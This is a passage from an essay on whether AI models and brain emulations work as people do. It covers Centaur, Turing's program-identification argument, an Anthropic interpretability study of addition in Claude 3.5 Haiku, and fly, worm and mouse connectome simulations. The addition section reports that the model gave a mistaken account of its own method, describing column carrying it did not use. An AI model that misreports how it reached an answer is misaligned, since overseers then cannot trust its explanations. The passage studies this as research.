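Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works quite differently inside. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that psychologists might learn nothing even from a Centaur with human limits, since "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation". The paper does call the collection of experiments a valuable resource.

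The original paper contains a partial answer, in a study of people choosing between two products. Four experts of varying reliability had rated each product good or bad. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices. Its explanation was that people take the product with more good ratings, and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule fitted the data better than three existing theories, but not as well as Centaur.

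The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new formula scored 71.7 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the first rule. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) notes that Binz and colleagues have since developed this into a method of refining a simple model step by step until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur.

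This makes Centaur useful, but the explanation is in the short formula. Centaur showed how much of people's behaviour was left to explain, and a large enough experiment could have shown the same thing.

Brain scans also leave open whether Centaur works as people do. Binz and colleagues recorded the numbers inside Centaur as it read a task, then used them to predict brain activity in 94 people who had done the same task. Centaur's numbers predicted it better than Llama's. However, any two systems that track which option has produced rewards will be similar inside in some way, even if they use that information differently. In a second study, of people reading sentences, the extra training improved the correlation by only 0.007.

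### Recovering a program from its behaviour

Turing gave a more general reason to doubt that matching people's choices will reveal how they make them. He was answering the argument that if people followed laws of behaviour, as machines do, somebody would have discovered those laws. He replied that observing even a machine for a reasonable time, "say a thousand years", would not reveal enough to predict its behaviour. His evidence was a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another.

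Identifying a program from its replies is hard even when the replies contain enough information to do it. Suppose the program is 1,000 bits long. A sixteen-figure reply carries about 53 bits, so twenty replies carry 1,060 bits, which should be enough in principle to eliminate nearly every program that behaves differently. But without some clue to the program's structure, an observer would have to try the candidates one by one, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰¹, which is far too many to search.

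An observer who found a program that gave all the right replies would not know whether the machine was running it, because many programs behave identically. The match is even less certain for Centaur. The researchers used about 10.7 million human choices to set the roughly 105 million parameters they added, so very different settings might fit the choices equally well.

Turing's argument has limits too. He chose a program whose replies looked scrambled, while people are regular enough for psychologists to predict some of what they do. His observer also sees only the replies. Someone who can measure response times and mistakes has more evidence, and someone who can open the machine has even more.

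### How a language model adds two numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models. They built a more readable copy of parts of the model from units called features, each of which becomes active for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer. To check a traced path, they could suppress some of its features in the real model and see whether the output changed as expected.

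When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One path estimated the answer at around 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using what was in effect a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only possibility that ends in 5.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described the school method of adding in columns and carrying the 1, but the researchers had found no such step. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from people's written descriptions, but had to develop its own method of doing it during training.

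A person who adds in columns also gets 95, but the two methods would lead to different mistakes. Either could produce 85, if the person forgot to carry or the model's estimate were too low. If the estimate were too high, the model might produce 105, which forgetting to carry can never do. Carrying should also slow the person down but not the model, which does about the same amount of calculation for each piece of text it writes.

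The false description sets the model apart from people less than it may appear. People also give confident but mistaken accounts of how they reached a decision, and some adults do estimate a sum before working out its last digit. The findings also depend on a simplified copy of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

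Still, the study is good evidence that the model is not strongly equivalent to a person who adds in columns, at least for this sum. It is also evidence against the foresight reading of the input-bound claim, because nobody at Anthropic designed the two paths, and the company's researchers had to study their own model to find them.

### Mapping and simulating brains

Brain emulation starts from the brain instead of behaviour. It aims to reproduce the neurons and their connections in software accurately enough for the behaviour to follow. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it.

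The table lists the best-known maps and some of the simulations that go with them.

| Animal | Mapped | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | All 302 neurons (1986) | 136 neurons and a body, which wriggles towards a target (2024) |
| Adult fruit fly | A whole brain of 139,255 neurons (2024) | Most of the brain, with some feeding and grooming responses (2024) |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells (2025) | About nine million neurons of the cortex, with electrical activity but no behaviour (2025) |
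| Human | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 57,000 cells (2024) | No brain from a complete map |

In the fruit fly simulation made by Philip Shiu and colleagues, every neuron follows the same simple rule. It adds up the signals it receives, the total fades over time, and the neuron fires if the total crosses a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on how many synapses, or contact points, the map shows between the two neurons. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the network and reached the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions about which neurons take part in this response.

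This is a considerable success for such a crude model, and it suggests that the wiring alone determines much about simple reflexes. But the simulated fly does not learn, and it has no hunger to change how it responds to sugar. The mouse simulation has many more neurons but is further from being an emulation, because its builders filled in the connections from general statistics instead of copying those of one mouse.

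A wiring map omits most of what determines how a neuron responds. Suppose a neuron has ten synapses from each of two others, and each active synapse adds one unit. If the neuron fires at 15 units, it needs both of the others to be active, but if it fires at 8, either is enough. The map looks the same for these two different computations. It also does not show how synapses change with experience, or how chemicals released into the surrounding fluid alter the behaviour of many neurons at once.

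Researchers have had a map of the roundworm's neural wiring since 1986, yet nobody has reproduced the animal's full range of behaviour. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated its neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The signals often did not travel as expected from the wiring, and some passed between neurons with no direct connection, apparently through chemicals.

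The neuron-replacement argument assumed a chip that copies everything a neuron does. No map yet supplies enough information to build one. Emulation is the only approach here that is meant to meet the third standard by copying the mechanism, and the fly model may come close to meeting that standard for a few of a fly's reflexes. It would fail the fourth standard, the same physical organisation, because it runs on an ordinary computer.

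Recordings of neural activity can supply some of the information missing from a wiring diagram. Using artificial networks, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed in 2025 that wiring alone often does not determine how the neurons will behave, but that adding recordings from a small share of them can make the activity of the rest predictable. Researchers can already record from much of the brain at once in flies and fish. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and surgeons can record from at most a few thousand of them.
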